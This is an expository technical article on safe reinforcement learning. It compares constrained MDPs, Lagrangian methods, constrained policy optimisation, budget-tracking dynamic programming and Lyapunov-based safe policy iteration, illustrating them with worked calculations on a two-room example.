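# Safe policy iteration compared with Lyapunov methods and shields in reinforcement learning

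## What it means to keep a learning agent safe

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, such as the program that steers a robot, learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. Those actions can be unsafe. Zhao, He and colleagues (2023), in *State-wise Safe Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a self-driving car that earns more reward by driving fast, which makes it more likely to hit something. Safe reinforcement learning therefore adds a requirement that the agent must meet while it pursues reward. Safe policy iteration, Lyapunov methods and shields are three ways to enforce such a requirement. They are hard to compare at first because authors use "safe" for quite different guarantees.

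### States, policies and values

The usual model is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a start state $s_0$, a reward $r(s,a)$ for taking action $a$ in state $s$, and the dynamics $P(s'\mid s,a)$, which give the probability that this action leads to state $s'$. A policy $\pi$ gives the probability $\pi(a\mid s)$ that the agent picks action $a$ in state $s$.

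The value function gives the total reward that the agent can expect from each state if it follows the policy:

$$V^\pi(s)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^t\, r(s_t,a_t)\;\Big|\;s_0=s\Big]$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. If every episode ends within a fixed number of steps, $\gamma$ can be 1.

Nobody needs to add up whole trajectories to find $V^\pi$. The Bellman operator takes any guess $V$ at the value function and updates it from the immediate reward and the guessed value of the next state:

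$$(T^\pi V)(s)=\sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\Big[r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,V(s')\Big]$$

The true value function is the only one that this update leaves unchanged. Repeating the update leads there from any starting guess, because for $\gamma<1$ the operator is a contraction, which means that it shrinks the distance between any two guesses:

$$\max_s\big|(T^\pi V)(s)-(T^\pi W)(s)\big|\;\le\;\gamma\,\max_s\big|V(s)-W(s)\big|$$

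With $\gamma=0.9$, a guess that is wrong by 10 is wrong by at most 3.5 after ten updates.

Policy iteration turns this into a way of finding a good policy. It first evaluates the current policy $\pi_k$, then picks in each state the action that looks best by that evaluation:

$$\pi_{k+1}(s)\in\arg\max_a\Big[r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,V^{\pi_k}(s')\Big]$$

Policy iteration is a dynamic programming method that breaks a long decision problem into one-step problems, one per state. The policy's value never falls in any state from one round to the next, and in a finite MDP the process ends at an optimal policy.

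### Two rooms and a budget

We can compare the methods by hand on a very small MDP. A random transition takes the agent from the start state to room A or room B, each with probability 1/2. The agent takes one action there, and the episode ends.

| Room | Action | Reward | Probability of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | safe | 0 | 0 |
| A | risky | 4 | 0.2 |
| B | safe | 0 | 0 |
| B | risky | 6 | 0.2 |

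The agent keeps the reward of a risky action even if the action fails. The safety budget limits the total probability of failure from the start state to 0.1.

Ordinary policy iteration ignores the last column. Suppose it begins with the policy that takes the safe action in both rooms, which never fails but has value 0 everywhere. The improvement step compares 0 with 4 in room A and 0 with 6 in room B, and switches to the risky action in both. The new policy earns ½ × 4 + ½ × 6 = 5 in expectation and fails with probability ½ × 0.2 + ½ × 0.2 = 0.2, twice the budget. A useful safe method should find a policy that earns more than 0 in expectation and fails with probability at most 0.1.

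### Three kinds of constraint

The most common constraint in the literature limits an expected total. Besides the reward, each step carries a constraint cost $d(s,a)\ge 0$, and the expected sum must stay within a budget $d_0$:

$$D^\pi(s_0)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t d(s_t,a_t)\Big]\le d_0$$

An MDP with such a constraint is a constrained MDP (CMDP). *A Lyapunov-based Approach to Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Chow, Nachum and colleagues, 2018) tested its algorithms on a 25-by-25 grid with obstacles, where each step on an obstacle has a cost of 1. The limit in the standard setting was 5, so a policy that runs over five obstacles per trip on average counts as safe under this definition.

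Another kind of constraint limits the probability that the agent ever enters a set $F$ of failure states:

$$\Pr_\pi\big(s_t\in F\text{ for some }t\big)\le\delta$$

A hard constraint tolerates no violation at any step. Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Feasible Policy Iteration for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, write it with a function $h$ that is positive exactly where a state violates the requirement:

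$$h(s_t)\le 0\quad\text{for every }t\ge 0$$

Zhao and colleagues illustrate a hard constraint with a robot that holds a glass and may release it only over a stable surface. A single violation breaks the glass, and obeying the constraint at other times does not repair it. A method must also look ahead to satisfy a hard constraint. A car speeding towards a wall ten metres away has not yet hit anything, but it may already be too late to brake and stop in time.

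A policy can meet one of the three constraints and violate another. Suppose a warehouse robot must keep off a wet patch of floor, each step on the patch has a cost of 1, and the expected cost per trip may not exceed 0.5. On one route, the robot skids onto the patch in one trip out of a hundred and spends 50 steps there. On another, it crosses a single wet tile in every second trip. Both routes have an expected cost of 0.5, so both meet the constraint on expected cost. The probability of stepping on the patch is 0.01 on the first route and 0.5 on the second, so a limit of 0.1 on that probability would allow only the first. Neither route meets the hard constraint, which requires the robot never to step on the patch.

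A limit on the expected number of unsafe steps also limits the probability of failure, because the probability of at least one unsafe step is never larger than the expected number of them (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024, *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*). But a low probability of failure does not guarantee a low expected number of unsafe steps. To guarantee a failure probability of at most 0.1 by limiting the expected number, the robot would have to average at most 0.1 unsafe steps per trip. That rules out the skidding route, even though it fails only once in a hundred trips.

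Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, stress that the two formulations are therefore not equivalent. They still trained their humanoid robot and drone with a cumulative cost, because the direct failure signal tended to stall learning, perhaps because it is sparse.

A limit on the probability of failure can be written exactly as a limit on expected cost if the state records whether the agent has already failed. Chow and colleagues add one bit to the state for this and count only the first failure as a cost, so the expected total cost equals the failure probability. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) equates the two without the extra bit, which is correct if the agent can fail only once per episode. The two-room example meets this condition, so a limit of 0.1 on expected cost is equivalent to a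 limit of 0.1 on the probability of failure.

Taking the risk in just one of the two rooms fails with probability ½ × 0.2 = 0.1. This meets the budget exactly but breaks a hard constraint in one episode out of ten. A hard constraint forbids both risks, so the agent earns 0. Wachi and colleagues observe more generally that formulations requiring safety with probability 1 usually bring more safety and less reward.

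Constraints that apply "at every step" may still limit only averages. One formulation in the survey by Wachi and colleagues requires only that the mean cost at each time step, taken over all possible runs, stay below a threshold, so individual runs may exceed it. *Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints* (Zuo, Stradi and colleagues, 2026) is stricter. It applies the threshold to the mean cost of each action in the state where the agent takes it, and adds up only the excesses. Suppose the threshold is 0.5 and two successive actions have mean costs of 0.9 and 0.1. A cumulative limit of 1.0 over the two steps would allow this, but the step-wise count records a violation of 0.4.

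### When the promise holds

Some methods guarantee safety only for the final policy. The Lagrangian method, a standard approach to CMDPs, adds the constraint cost to the objective with an adjustable penalty weight. Chow and colleagues point out that its policy becomes safe only in the limit, and that intermediate policies may exceed the budget. This is tolerable when training runs in a simulator, but a robot training on physical hardware carries out those intermediate policies in the real world.

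A stronger guarantee covers every policy that the method produces during training. The safe policy iteration of Chow and colleagues gives this guarantee for expected cost. If the current policy is within the budget, the next one is too. The method must start from a baseline policy that already satisfies the constraint.

Failures can still occur during training even if every policy the agent tries is safe. Suppose each policy it tries in the two rooms fails with probability exactly 0.1, which is within the budget. Over 20 training episodes, the chance of at least one failure is $1-0.9^{20}$, or about 88 per cent, and over 1,000 episodes the expected number of failures is 100. The budget applies to each episode separately and does not limit the total. If a single failure would destroy the robot, a per-episode budget of 0.1 is the wrong constraint, even if the algorithm always satisfies it.

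The guarantee can also cover every action. A component checks each action just before the agent takes it and intervenes if necessary. If the constraint is hard and the model is correct, the agent never violates the constraint, even at the start of training, when its own policy may be close to random.

Methods that permit some safety violations during learning need a way to count them, and some counts can hide large violations. *Improved Regret Bound for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) distinguishes three standards. The loosest adds up the amounts by which policies go over or under the budget, so the two can cancel. In the two-room example, an agent that alternates between taking both risks and taking neither would score zero, although its failure probability is 0.2 in every other episode. A stricter count adds only the overshoots, which for this agent total 5 over a hundred episodes.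 The strictest standard allows no overshoot in any episode.

### Known and unknown dynamics

A method with known dynamics is given the transition probabilities, so it can calculate the failure probability of any policy before the agent moves, as in the calculations above, which used 0.2. The resulting guarantee is only as good as the model. If a risky action actually fails with probability 0.3, a policy that takes the risk in one room fails with probability 0.15, and the calculation will not reveal the error.

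When the dynamics are unknown, the agent has to estimate the risk from experience, and estimates from small samples are unreliable. An action that fails with probability 0.2 will still succeed ten times in a row about 11 per cent of the time. Guarantees about the risk are therefore themselves probabilistic, because they can fail when the data are unrepresentative. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves such a guarantee: the policy of every episode satisfies the constraint with high probability. Mestres and colleagues bound the violation throughout training, also with high probability, by the bias of their estimates plus a sampling error that shrinks with more trial runs per update.

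Zuo and colleagues accept violations during exploration but limit the total. In their analysis, the total grows roughly with the square root of the number of episodes, so the average per episode tends to zero. Because they accept these violations, they don't need to know a safe policy beforehand, though one must exist.

Methods meant to guarantee safety during training usually rely on stronger assumptions. For the methods in the survey by Zhao and colleagues, these include a full model of the dynamics, a simulator used in place of the real system, or a bound on how sharply the dynamics can change between neighbouring states.

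### Three families that overlap

Safe policy iteration alternates between evaluation and improvement, as ordinary policy iteration does, but changes the improvement step so that the new policy still respects the constraint. A Lyapunov method uses a function of the state that does not increase under the policy, or does not increase in expectation where outcomes are random, to replace a limit on whole trajectories with a test at each state. A shield is a component outside the learner that allows, blocks or replaces an action. In *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) define shields that depend on a model of the environment but not on the agent's policy.

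Safe policy iteration, Lyapunov methods and shields are families of techniques, and a single algorithm can belong to more than one. Chow and colleagues' safe policy iteration uses a Lyapunov function to determine which policies the improvement step may consider. Heck and colleagues build their basic shield from the lowest failure probability that any policy can achieve from each state, which dynamic programming computes. Zhao and colleagues describe a later Lyapunov method that corrects the learner's proposed action at each step, which is nearly what a shield does.

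Safe policy iteration and feasible policy iteration have similar names but different constraints. Chow and colleagues' safe policy iteration keeps expected cost within a budget in a random environment. Yang and colleagues' feasible policy iteration, published five years later, requires $h(s_t)\le 0$ at every step and assumes that each action has one certain outcome. These differences make it easier to accept Yang and colleagues' claim that theirs is the first foundational dynamic programming algorithm for safe reinforcement learning.

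## Why the ordinary Bellman equation fails under a safety budget

Ordinary policy iteration can improve a policy one state at a time because the best action in a state depends only on what can happen from there on. This no longer holds under a safety budget, which limits the total risk counted from the start state. The risk a policy may take in one state then depends on the risk it would take in other states, including some the agent may never enter.

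### The constrained problem

An optimal policy for a CMDP earns the most reward among the policies that stay within the budget:

$$\max_\pi V^\pi(s_0)\quad\text{subject to}\quad D^\pi(s_0)\le d_0$$

In the two-room example, let $p_A$ and $p_B$ be the probabilities that the policy takes the risky action in room A and in room B. The agent enters each room half the time, so

$$V^\pi(s_0)=2p_A+3p_B,\qquad D^\pi(s_0)=0.1\,p_A+0.1\,p_B$$

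With a budget of 0.1, the constraint becomes $p_A+p_B\le 1$. Both risks use the same amount of the budget, but the one in B gives more reward, so the best plan takes the risk only in B and earns 3.

The best action in room B depends on what the policy does in room A. If the policy plays safe in A, the risky action is best in B, but if it always takes the risk in A, it uses up the whole budget and can only take the safe action in B. The actions, rewards and dynamics in B are the same in both cases, so the best action there can't be determined by calculating only from B onward.

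Imposing the limit of 0.1 in each room separately is safe, because the failure probability from the start state is the average over the two rooms. But the agent can then take each risk only half the time, so it earns 2.5 instead of 3.

A budget can also force the policy to randomise. An ordinary finite MDP always has an optimal deterministic policy, which picks one fixed action in each state. Suppose the budget in the example is 0.05. Always taking the risk in even one room fails with probability 0.1, so the only deterministic policy that meets the budget never takes a risk and earns 0. A policy that takes the risk in B half the time meets the budget and earns 1.5. Feinberg and Shwartz (1996), in *Constrained discounted dynamic programming*, describe optimal policies for which the number of constraints limits the randomisation along any trajectory. The example has one constraint, and its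 best policy randomises in one room.

Chow and colleagues rely on a theorem by Eitan Altman that if every episode ends within a fixed time and any policy meets the constraint, some optimal policy depends only on the current state. In *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025) point out that in problems the theorem does not cover, such a policy may not exist if rewards are discounted and the constraint cost is not. That combination is natural when the constraint is a failure probability, because a failure late in the task is as bad as an early one.

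### Planning again halfway

Suppose the agent follows the best plan and arrives in room B. From there, the plan fails with probability 0.2. If the agent replans from B with the same limit of 0.1, it has to abandon the plan and take the risk only half the time, earning 3 in that room instead of 6. An agent that replans in A will start taking the risk there half the time. On average, the replanning agent earns 2.5, the same as if the limit had applied in each room separately.

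Replanning only lowers the reward in this example, but in other cases it can break the limit. *On constrained Markov decision processes* (Haviv, 1996) shows that even a unique optimal policy can violate Bellman's principle of optimality, the principle that the rest of an optimal plan is optimal from every state the plan reaches. *On Bellman's principle with inequality constraints* (Chong, Miller and Adaska, 2011) works through Haviv's example. The agent may spend at most 12.5 per cent of its time in bad states, on average. With probability one half, it enters a region where it spends 20 per cent of its time in bad states whatever it does. Otherwise it reaches a state $y$ and chooses between action $a$, which earns $10 per step, and action $b$, which earns $20 per step but means spending 10 per cent of its time in bad states.

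At the start, a plan to choose $b$ at $y$ has an average of ½ × 20 + ½ × 10 = 15 per cent, which is over the limit, so the optimal plan chooses $a$. But an agent that replans at $y$ finds that the 10 per cent for $b$ is below 12.5 and switches. Its policy then breaks the limit, even though it solved both planning problems correctly.

Chong and colleagues restore a form of Bellman's principle by changing the limit along the way. Let $L$ be the limit that remains at $y$. The region outside the agent's control accounts for ½ × 0.2 of the 0.125, so

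$$\tfrac12\times 0.2+\tfrac12 L=0.125,\qquad L=0.05$$

With this limit, $a$ is the right choice at $y$ too. The same calculation for room B gives ½ × 0 + ½$L$ = 0.1, so $L$ = 0.2, and the original plan remains optimal there.

These remaining limits can be very loose in rare situations. Chong and colleagues give the example of a person who wants to limit the chance of going broke and has a tiny chance of winning the lottery. If a win is unlikely enough, the optimal plan is to squander the winnings, because going broke after a win hardly changes the overall chance of going broke. Similarly, if the agent entered room B only one time in ten and always acted safely in A, a budget of 0.1 would permit an action in B that is certain to fail.

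Haviv's remedy was to apply the limit to each run, with probability 1, instead of to the average. Chong and colleagues note that no policy can then satisfy it in his example, since half of all runs end up in the region with 20 per cent. They would apply limits only to consequences that the agent's decisions can affect, which makes $b$ the right choice from the start. Whether this is acceptable depends on the limit's purpose. If bad states wear out a machine, the wear counts even when the agent could not have avoided it.

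### Solving for all states at once

The oldest way around the problem is to give up choosing actions state by state. Let $\rho(s,a)$ be the expected number of times that a policy takes action $a$ in state $s$, with later visits discounted:

$$\rho(s,a)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t\ge0}\gamma^t\,\mathbf 1\{s_t=s,\,a_t=a\}\Big]$$

Expected reward and expected cost are both simple sums over these visits, so the CMDP becomes

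$$\max_{\rho\ge 0}\sum_{s,a}\rho(s,a)\,r(s,a)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\sum_{s,a}\rho(s,a)\,d(s,a)\le d_0$$

$$\sum_a\rho(s,a)=\mathbf 1\{s=s_0\}+\gamma\sum_{s',a'}P(s\mid s',a')\,\rho(s',a')\quad\text{for every }s$$

The last line requires that the agent leave each state as often as it starts or arrives there. The objective and constraints are linear in $\rho$, so this is a linear program, and standard solvers can find its exact optimum. Normalizing $\rho$ over the actions in each state then gives the policy, $\pi(a\mid s)=\rho(s,a)/\sum_{a'}\rho(s,a')$.

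For the two rooms, let $x_A$ and $x_B$ be the expected numbers of risky actions in A and B. The agent visits each room half a time per episode on average, so the program is

$$\max\;4x_A+6x_B\quad\text{subject to}\quad 0.2x_A+0.2x_B\le0.1,\quad 0\le x_A,x_B\le\tfrac12$$

The constraint allows $x_A+x_B$ to reach ½. The optimal policy has $x_A=0$ and $x_B=½$. Its value is 3, and it takes the risky action in B with probability ½ ÷ ½ = 1. With a budget of 0.05, $x_A+x_B$ can only reach ¼, so the optimal policy has $x_B=¼$. Its value is 1.5, and it takes the risky action in B with probability ¼ ÷ ½ = ½.

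Altman's textbook (Routledge, 1999) gives the standard account of this linear programming method. Dufour and Piunovskiy (2013), in *The Expected Total Cost Criterion for Markov Decision Processes under Constraints*, used it to study total costs over an infinite horizon. They proved that, under some technical conditions, the linear program has the same optimal value as the constrained problem, and a randomised policy that depends only on the current state attains it.

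The program's drawback is that it needs the dynamics and one variable for every pair of state and action. A 25-by-25 grid with four moves per cell is easy to solve with its 2,500 variables, but a robot arm with ten joints and 20 positions per joint has about ten trillion states. Chow and colleagues give this difficulty with large or unknown models as a main reason CMDPs had not become popular in reinforcement learning.

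### Putting a price on risk

A Lagrange multiplier $\lambda\ge0$ turns the constraint into a price. The agent maximises

$$L(\pi,\lambda)=V^\pi(s_0)-\lambda\big(D^\pi(s_0)-d_0\big)$$

For a fixed $\lambda$ this is an ordinary MDP with reward $r(s,a)-\lambda d(s,a)$, plus a constant. The Bellman equation works again because the penalty for risk in B doesn't depend on what the policy does in A. The risky action is worth $4-0.2\lambda$ in A and $6-0.2\lambda$ in B, so the agent should take the risk in A if $\lambda$ is below 20 and in B if $\lambda$ is below 30.

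The maximum of $L$ over all policies is the dual function:

$$g(\lambda)=\tfrac12\max(0,\,4-0.2\lambda)+\tfrac12\max(0,\,6-0.2\lambda)+0.1\lambda$$

| Multiplier | Best policy at this price | Failure probability | Dual function |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | risky in both rooms | 0.2 | 5 |
| 10 | risky in both rooms | 0.2 | 4 |
| 25 | risky in B only | 0.1 | 3 |
| 40 | safe in both rooms | 0 | 4 |

Each value of $g$ is an upper bound on the return of any safe policy, because the penalty term never lowers the return of a policy within the budget. The lowest bound is the dual value. In the example, $g$ falls from 5 to 3 as $\lambda$ rises to 20, stays at 3 until $\lambda$ reaches 30, and then rises again. Any multiplier from 20 to 30 therefore gives the dual value of 3, which equals the return of the best safe policy.

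Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019) proved in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* that this agreement between the dual value and the constrained optimum holds whenever rewards are bounded and some policy meets every constraint with room to spare. The result is surprising because expected reward is generally not a concave function of the policy, and problems without that concavity often have a duality gap. Their proof uses the fact that if two policies have visits $\rho_1$ and $\rho_2$, every weighted average of the two is also the visits of some policy. The best reward is therefore a concave function of the budget, so each extra unit of budget adds no more reward than the one before.

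The two rooms show why a range of penalties per unit of risk works. The first 0.1 of budget goes to the risk in B and earns 30 per unit. The next 0.1 goes to the risk in A and earns 20 per unit. At a budget of exactly 0.1, the agent should take the risk in B but not the one in A, and any penalty between 20 and 30 has that effect.

Paternain and colleagues also show that neural-network policies lose almost nothing if they can imitate any policy closely enough. How close they must be depends on the discount factor. If the action probabilities in each state are off by up to $\epsilon$ in total, the visit distribution, scaled to sum to 1, is off by at most $\epsilon/(1-\gamma)$. For $\epsilon=0.01$ and $\gamma=0.99$, that bound is 1, which is half the distance between two distributions that don't overlap.

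None of this makes the policies safe on the way to the right price. A typical algorithm starts from $\lambda=0$, finds a good policy for the current price, measures its cost and adjusts:

$$\lambda\leftarrow\max\big(0,\;\lambda+\eta\,(D^\pi(s_0)-d_0)\big)$$

With a step size $\eta$ of 80, the multiplier in the example goes through 0, 8 and 16 before it settles at 24. The first three policies take both risks and fail with probability 0.2, twice the budget. A step size of 8 would produce at least 25 such policies. Starting with a very large multiplier would avoid the problem here, because the agent would begin by taking no risks. But nobody knows in advance how large the multiplier must be, and too large a step down can take it below the safe range.

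Sometimes the policies never settle. With a budget of 0.05, the best multiplier is 30, where the two actions in B have equal value. A step size of 80 makes the multiplier alternate forever between 28 and 32. At 28 the agent takes the risk in B and fails with probability 0.1, and at 32 it takes no risk. The average is right, with a reward of 1.5 and a failure probability of 0.05, but stopping the algorithm at an arbitrary moment yields a policy that either fails at twice the budgeted rate or earns no reward.

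Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021), in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, show that this is a general weakness. In their example, an agent must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions and as much of the rest as possible in a third region between them. Choosing at random between the two available moves is optimal, but no fixed weighting of the rewards can ensure that the agent learns a policy that meets both requirements. The same four researchers had written in 2019 that algorithms of this type converge to the optimal solution. They qualified this in 2021, finding that the dual value is correct but that one cannot always recover a good policy from it.

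Calvo-Fullana and colleagues train a policy $\pi(a\mid s,\lambda)$ for all values of the multiplier $\lambda$ and keep updating $\lambda$ after training, while the agent acts. They prove that the agent's long-run averages then meet the constraints with probability 1, and that its reward is within a small margin of the optimum, proportional to the step size. Because the guarantee covers only long-run averages, the agent can still exceed the limits for a while. This may suit a patrol robot that has to divide its time, but it offers little protection if a single failure would do serious harm.

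### Small steps towards a better policy

Constrained policy optimisation (CPO), which Achiam and colleagues introduced in 2017, is designed to keep every policy during training close to the budget. It is a policy-gradient method, meaning it adjusts the parameters of a policy, usually a neural network, in a direction that raises expected reward. Chow and colleagues describe it as an extension of trust-region policy optimisation, which allows only small changes at each update. CPO estimates how small changes would affect reward and cost, then, among those whose estimated cost is within the budget, picks the one with the highest estimated reward.

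Suppose the current policy in the two rooms takes each risk half the time. It fails with probability 0.1 and earns 2.5. If an update may change each probability by at most 0.1, the best permitted update raises $p_B$ to 0.6 and lowers $p_A$ to 0.4, which earns 2.6 at the same risk. Four more updates reach the best plan, and none of the policies along the way exceeds the budget.

In longer problems the estimates are not exact, because a new policy also changes which states the agent visits. Achiam and colleagues bound the resulting error. If $\delta$ limits the average difference between the old and the new policy, measured as Kullback–Leibler divergence, then

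$$D^{\pi_{k+1}}(s_0)\le d_0+\frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the largest change in expected cost, over all states, from choosing one action with the new policy and then returning to the old one. The bound can be very loose. With $\gamma=0.99$, $\delta=0.01$ and $\epsilon=0.1$, it allows an excess of about 140, while an agent that incurred a cost of 1 at every step for ever would accumulate a discounted total of 100. So although Chow and colleagues call CPO's policies safe during training, the theorem only limits how far they can exceed the budget, and that limit grows with the size of the updates and the length of the horizon.

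If the policy exceeds the budget, a single small update may not be enough to bring it back. CPO then temporarily ignores reward and takes the step that reduces cost fastest. Starting from a policy that always takes both risks, with the same limit of 0.1 on each change, CPO would need five such steps to return to the budget. Chow and colleagues say the method scales well, but find its convergence hard to analyse and its approach hard to transfer to other learning algorithms.

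### Carrying the remaining budget along

The limit that Chong and colleagues calculated for later states suggests another repair. If the agent carries its remaining budget $b$ with it as part of the state, the best action depends only on the present again. In each state the agent chooses action probabilities $\pi(a)$ and decides how much budget $\beta(a,s')$ to pass on to each possible next state:

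$$V(s,b)=\max_{\pi,\beta}\sum_a\pi(a)\Big[r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,V\big(s',\beta(a,s')\big)\Big]$$

$$\text{subject to}\quad\sum_a\pi(a)\Big[d(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,\beta(a,s')\Big]\le b$$

If no policy from $s$ can stay within $b$, the value is $-\infty$.

The example takes two steps, working backwards. In room A, a budget of $b$ allows the risky action with probability $b/0.2$, so $V(A,b)=20b$ until it reaches 4 at $b=0.2$. In the same way $V(B,b)=30b$ until it reaches 6. At the start state the agent divides its budget between the rooms:

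$$V(s_0,0.1)=\max\big[\tfrac12V(A,b_A)+\tfrac12V(B,b_B)\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad\tfrac12b_A+\tfrac12b_B\le0.1$$

The best division is $b_A=0$ and $b_B=0.2$, which gives a value of 3. The agent arrives in B with a budget of 0.2, and replanning there gives the same plan. If the initial budget is 0.05, $b_B$ is 0.1 and the value is 1.5.

This idea has several variants. *Dynamic programming in constrained Markov decision processes* (Piunovskiy, 2006) credits Chen and Blankenship (2004) with choosing a budget for each next state. *Constrained Markovian decision processes* (Piunovskiy and Mao, 2000) had already constructed optimal policies by dynamic programming. According to Piunovskiy, that version pairs the budget with the probability distribution over all states, so one decision covers both rooms. *A Time Consistent Formulation of Risk Constrained Stochastic Optimal Control* (2015) uses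 a related quantity, a "risk-to-go", to obtain a policy for Haviv's example that replanning does not change.

Piunovskiy himself treats a stricter limit, on the cost that the agent actually incurs in each run. The agent subtracts each cost from its budget as it goes, with no need to divide the budget up, and any run that exceeds the budget counts as an infinite loss. In his example, a server can work faster at an extra cost per step, and the best policy is to work fast whenever a customer is waiting and the remaining budget allows it. For the two rooms, this limit would amount to a hard constraint, because a single failure costs 1 and the budget is 0.1. In 2022, Sootla and colleagues brought a similar record of past cost into reinforcement learning. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues describe that method as adding the accumulated cost to the state and using it to reshape the objective. Their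 own method instead lets the agent choose its future safety levels and builds a shield from them.

Tracking the budget adds a continuous variable to the state. The simplest solution is to allow only a finite set of budget levels. With 101 levels, a grid of 625 cells grows to 63,125 states, which is still manageable. Choosing budgets for the next states is harder, because an action with four possible next states has $101^4$, or about 104 million, ways to assign levels to them.

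Using coarser budget levels reduces computation but also lowers the reward. Suppose the rooms can only receive budgets of 0, 0.15 or 0.3. Room B cannot have 0.3, because half of 0.3 exceeds 0.1, so it gets 0.15 and the agent earns 2.25 instead of 3. Safe policy iteration avoids the extra variable by using a Lyapunov function to set one limit for each state beforehand.

### Limits that hold after every history

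Some designers may prefer to change the constraint so that a dangerous situation is never acceptable just because it is rare. *Subprocess-Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Gan and Mandal, 2026) requires the expected future cost to stay below a limit $\theta(s)$ after every possible history. With a limit of 0.1 in each of the two rooms, the best policy takes each risk half the time and earns 2.5. This is 0.5 less than under the ordinary CMDP, but the guarantee still holds once the agent has entered a room.

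Under the stricter constraint, a policy with memory can earn more reward than any policy that depends only on the current state. In an example from Gan and Mandal, the agent starts in $s_1$ or $s_2$ with equal probability and always moves on to $s_3$, where one action has a reward and a cost of 1 and the other has neither. The cost limit is 0 at $s_1$ and 1 elsewhere. A memoryless policy can never take the reward at $s_3$, because taking it with any positive probability would violate the limit at $s_1$. A policy with memory of the starting state can take the reward after $s_2$ and refuse it after $s_1$. Gan and Mandal also prove that finding even a nearly optimal memoryless policy is NP-hard, so probably no efficient algorithm exists.

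Policies with memory are easier to compute. Gan and Mandal use value-set iteration, a form of dynamic programming that gives each state a set of achievable pairs of reward and cost instead of a single value. In room B the possible pairs lie on a line from (0, 0) to (6, 0.2), and the limit cuts it off at (3, 0.1). In A the line ends at (2, 0.1). Averaging the two end points gives (2.5, 0.1) at the start state. The agent only has to remember the pair it is currently aiming for, however long its history is.

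The update on sets is generally not a contraction, so the usual convergence proof does not apply. Gan and Mandal prove convergence another way and obtain a polynomial-time algorithm. Its policy comes within a chosen $\epsilon$ of the best reward and may exceed each limit by up to a chosen $\delta$. A designer who cannot accept any excess would have to lower every limit by $\delta$ first, which works only if some policy can still meet the lower limits.

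## Safe policy iteration with a Lyapunov limit at each state

Gan and Mandal's problem has a limit for every state. Chow and colleagues start with a single budget at the initial state and use it to calculate a limit for every other state. The agent can then choose its actions state by state while staying within the overall budget.

A Lyapunov function assigns these limits. In control theory, such a function often measures something like energy, which a stable system keeps losing. Here it measures how much constraint cost the agent may still incur. Earlier reinforcement learning researchers designed their Lyapunov functions by hand, whereas Chow and colleagues compute theirs with a linear program.

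### Limits that add up to the budget

Let $L(s)$ be the limit in state $s$. The Bellman operator for the constraint cost adds the cost expected in this step to the average limit at the next state:

$$(T_d^\pi L)(s)=\sum_a\pi(a\mid s)\Big[d(s,a)+\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,L(s')\Big]$$

There is no discount factor because every episode ends within a fixed time.

If any policy meets the budget, ordinary dynamic programming can find a baseline policy $\pi_B$ by minimising the constraint cost and ignoring reward. A Lyapunov function for this baseline is any function $L\ge 0$ that is zero once the episode has ended and satisfies

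$$(T_d^{\pi_B}L)(s)\le L(s)\ \text{ for every other state }s,\qquad L(s_0)\le d_0$$

The baseline's own expected cost $D^{\pi_B}$ meets these conditions, so there is always at least one Lyapunov function.

Other policies can now be tested against $L$. The set of action probabilities that pass the test in state $s$ is

$$\mathcal F_L(s)=\big\{\pi(\cdot\mid s):(T_d^\pi L)(s)\le L(s)\big\}$$

A policy that passes in every state meets the budget. At the start state, passing means that the expected cost of the first step plus the expected limit at the second state is at most $L(s_0)$. The policy also passes at the second state, so we can replace the limit there by the expected cost of the second step plus the expected limit at the third state. After $n$ steps this gives

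$$\mathbb E_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{n-1}d(s_t,a_t)\Big]+\mathbb E_\pi\big[L(s_n)\big]\le L(s_0)\le d_0$$

Because $L$ is never negative, the expected cost can't exceed $d_0$ however long the episode lasts.

*SCPO* (2023) restates this proof and derives a bound on the limits. For any policy that passes the test, the probability of being in state $s$ at a given step, multiplied by $L(s)$, is at most $d_0$. If the agent is in a state at a given step in half of all episodes, the limit there can be at most twice the budget, and if it is there in one episode out of a hundred, at most a hundred times the budget.

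In the two-room example, the risky action has an expected cost of 0.2. Suppose the limits are 0 in room A, 0.2 in room B and 0.1 at the start state. These limits form a Lyapunov function for the baseline policy, which always plays safe, since ½ × 0 + ½ × 0.2 = 0.1. The test then allows the risky action in B but not in A, and the agent earns 3, the optimum. If the limit is 0.1 everywhere, the test allows the risky action half the time in each room, and the agent earns 2.5. If the baseline's own cost is the Lyapunov function, all limits are 0 and the agent earns nothing. All three sets of limits are safe, so the difficulty is finding limits that permit a good policy.

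### A Bellman equation that respects the limits

Once the limits are fixed, Chow and colleagues can define a safe Bellman operator that considers only action probabilities that pass the test. They minimise a cost, but the operator has the same form for rewards:

$$(T_L V)(s)=\max_{\pi(\cdot\mid s)\in\mathcal F_L(s)}\ \sum_a\pi(a\mid s)\Big[r(s,a)+\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,V(s')\Big]$$

The best action in room B no longer depends on what the policy does in room A. With limits of 0 and 0.2, the operator gives values of 0 in A, 6 in B and 3 at the start state.

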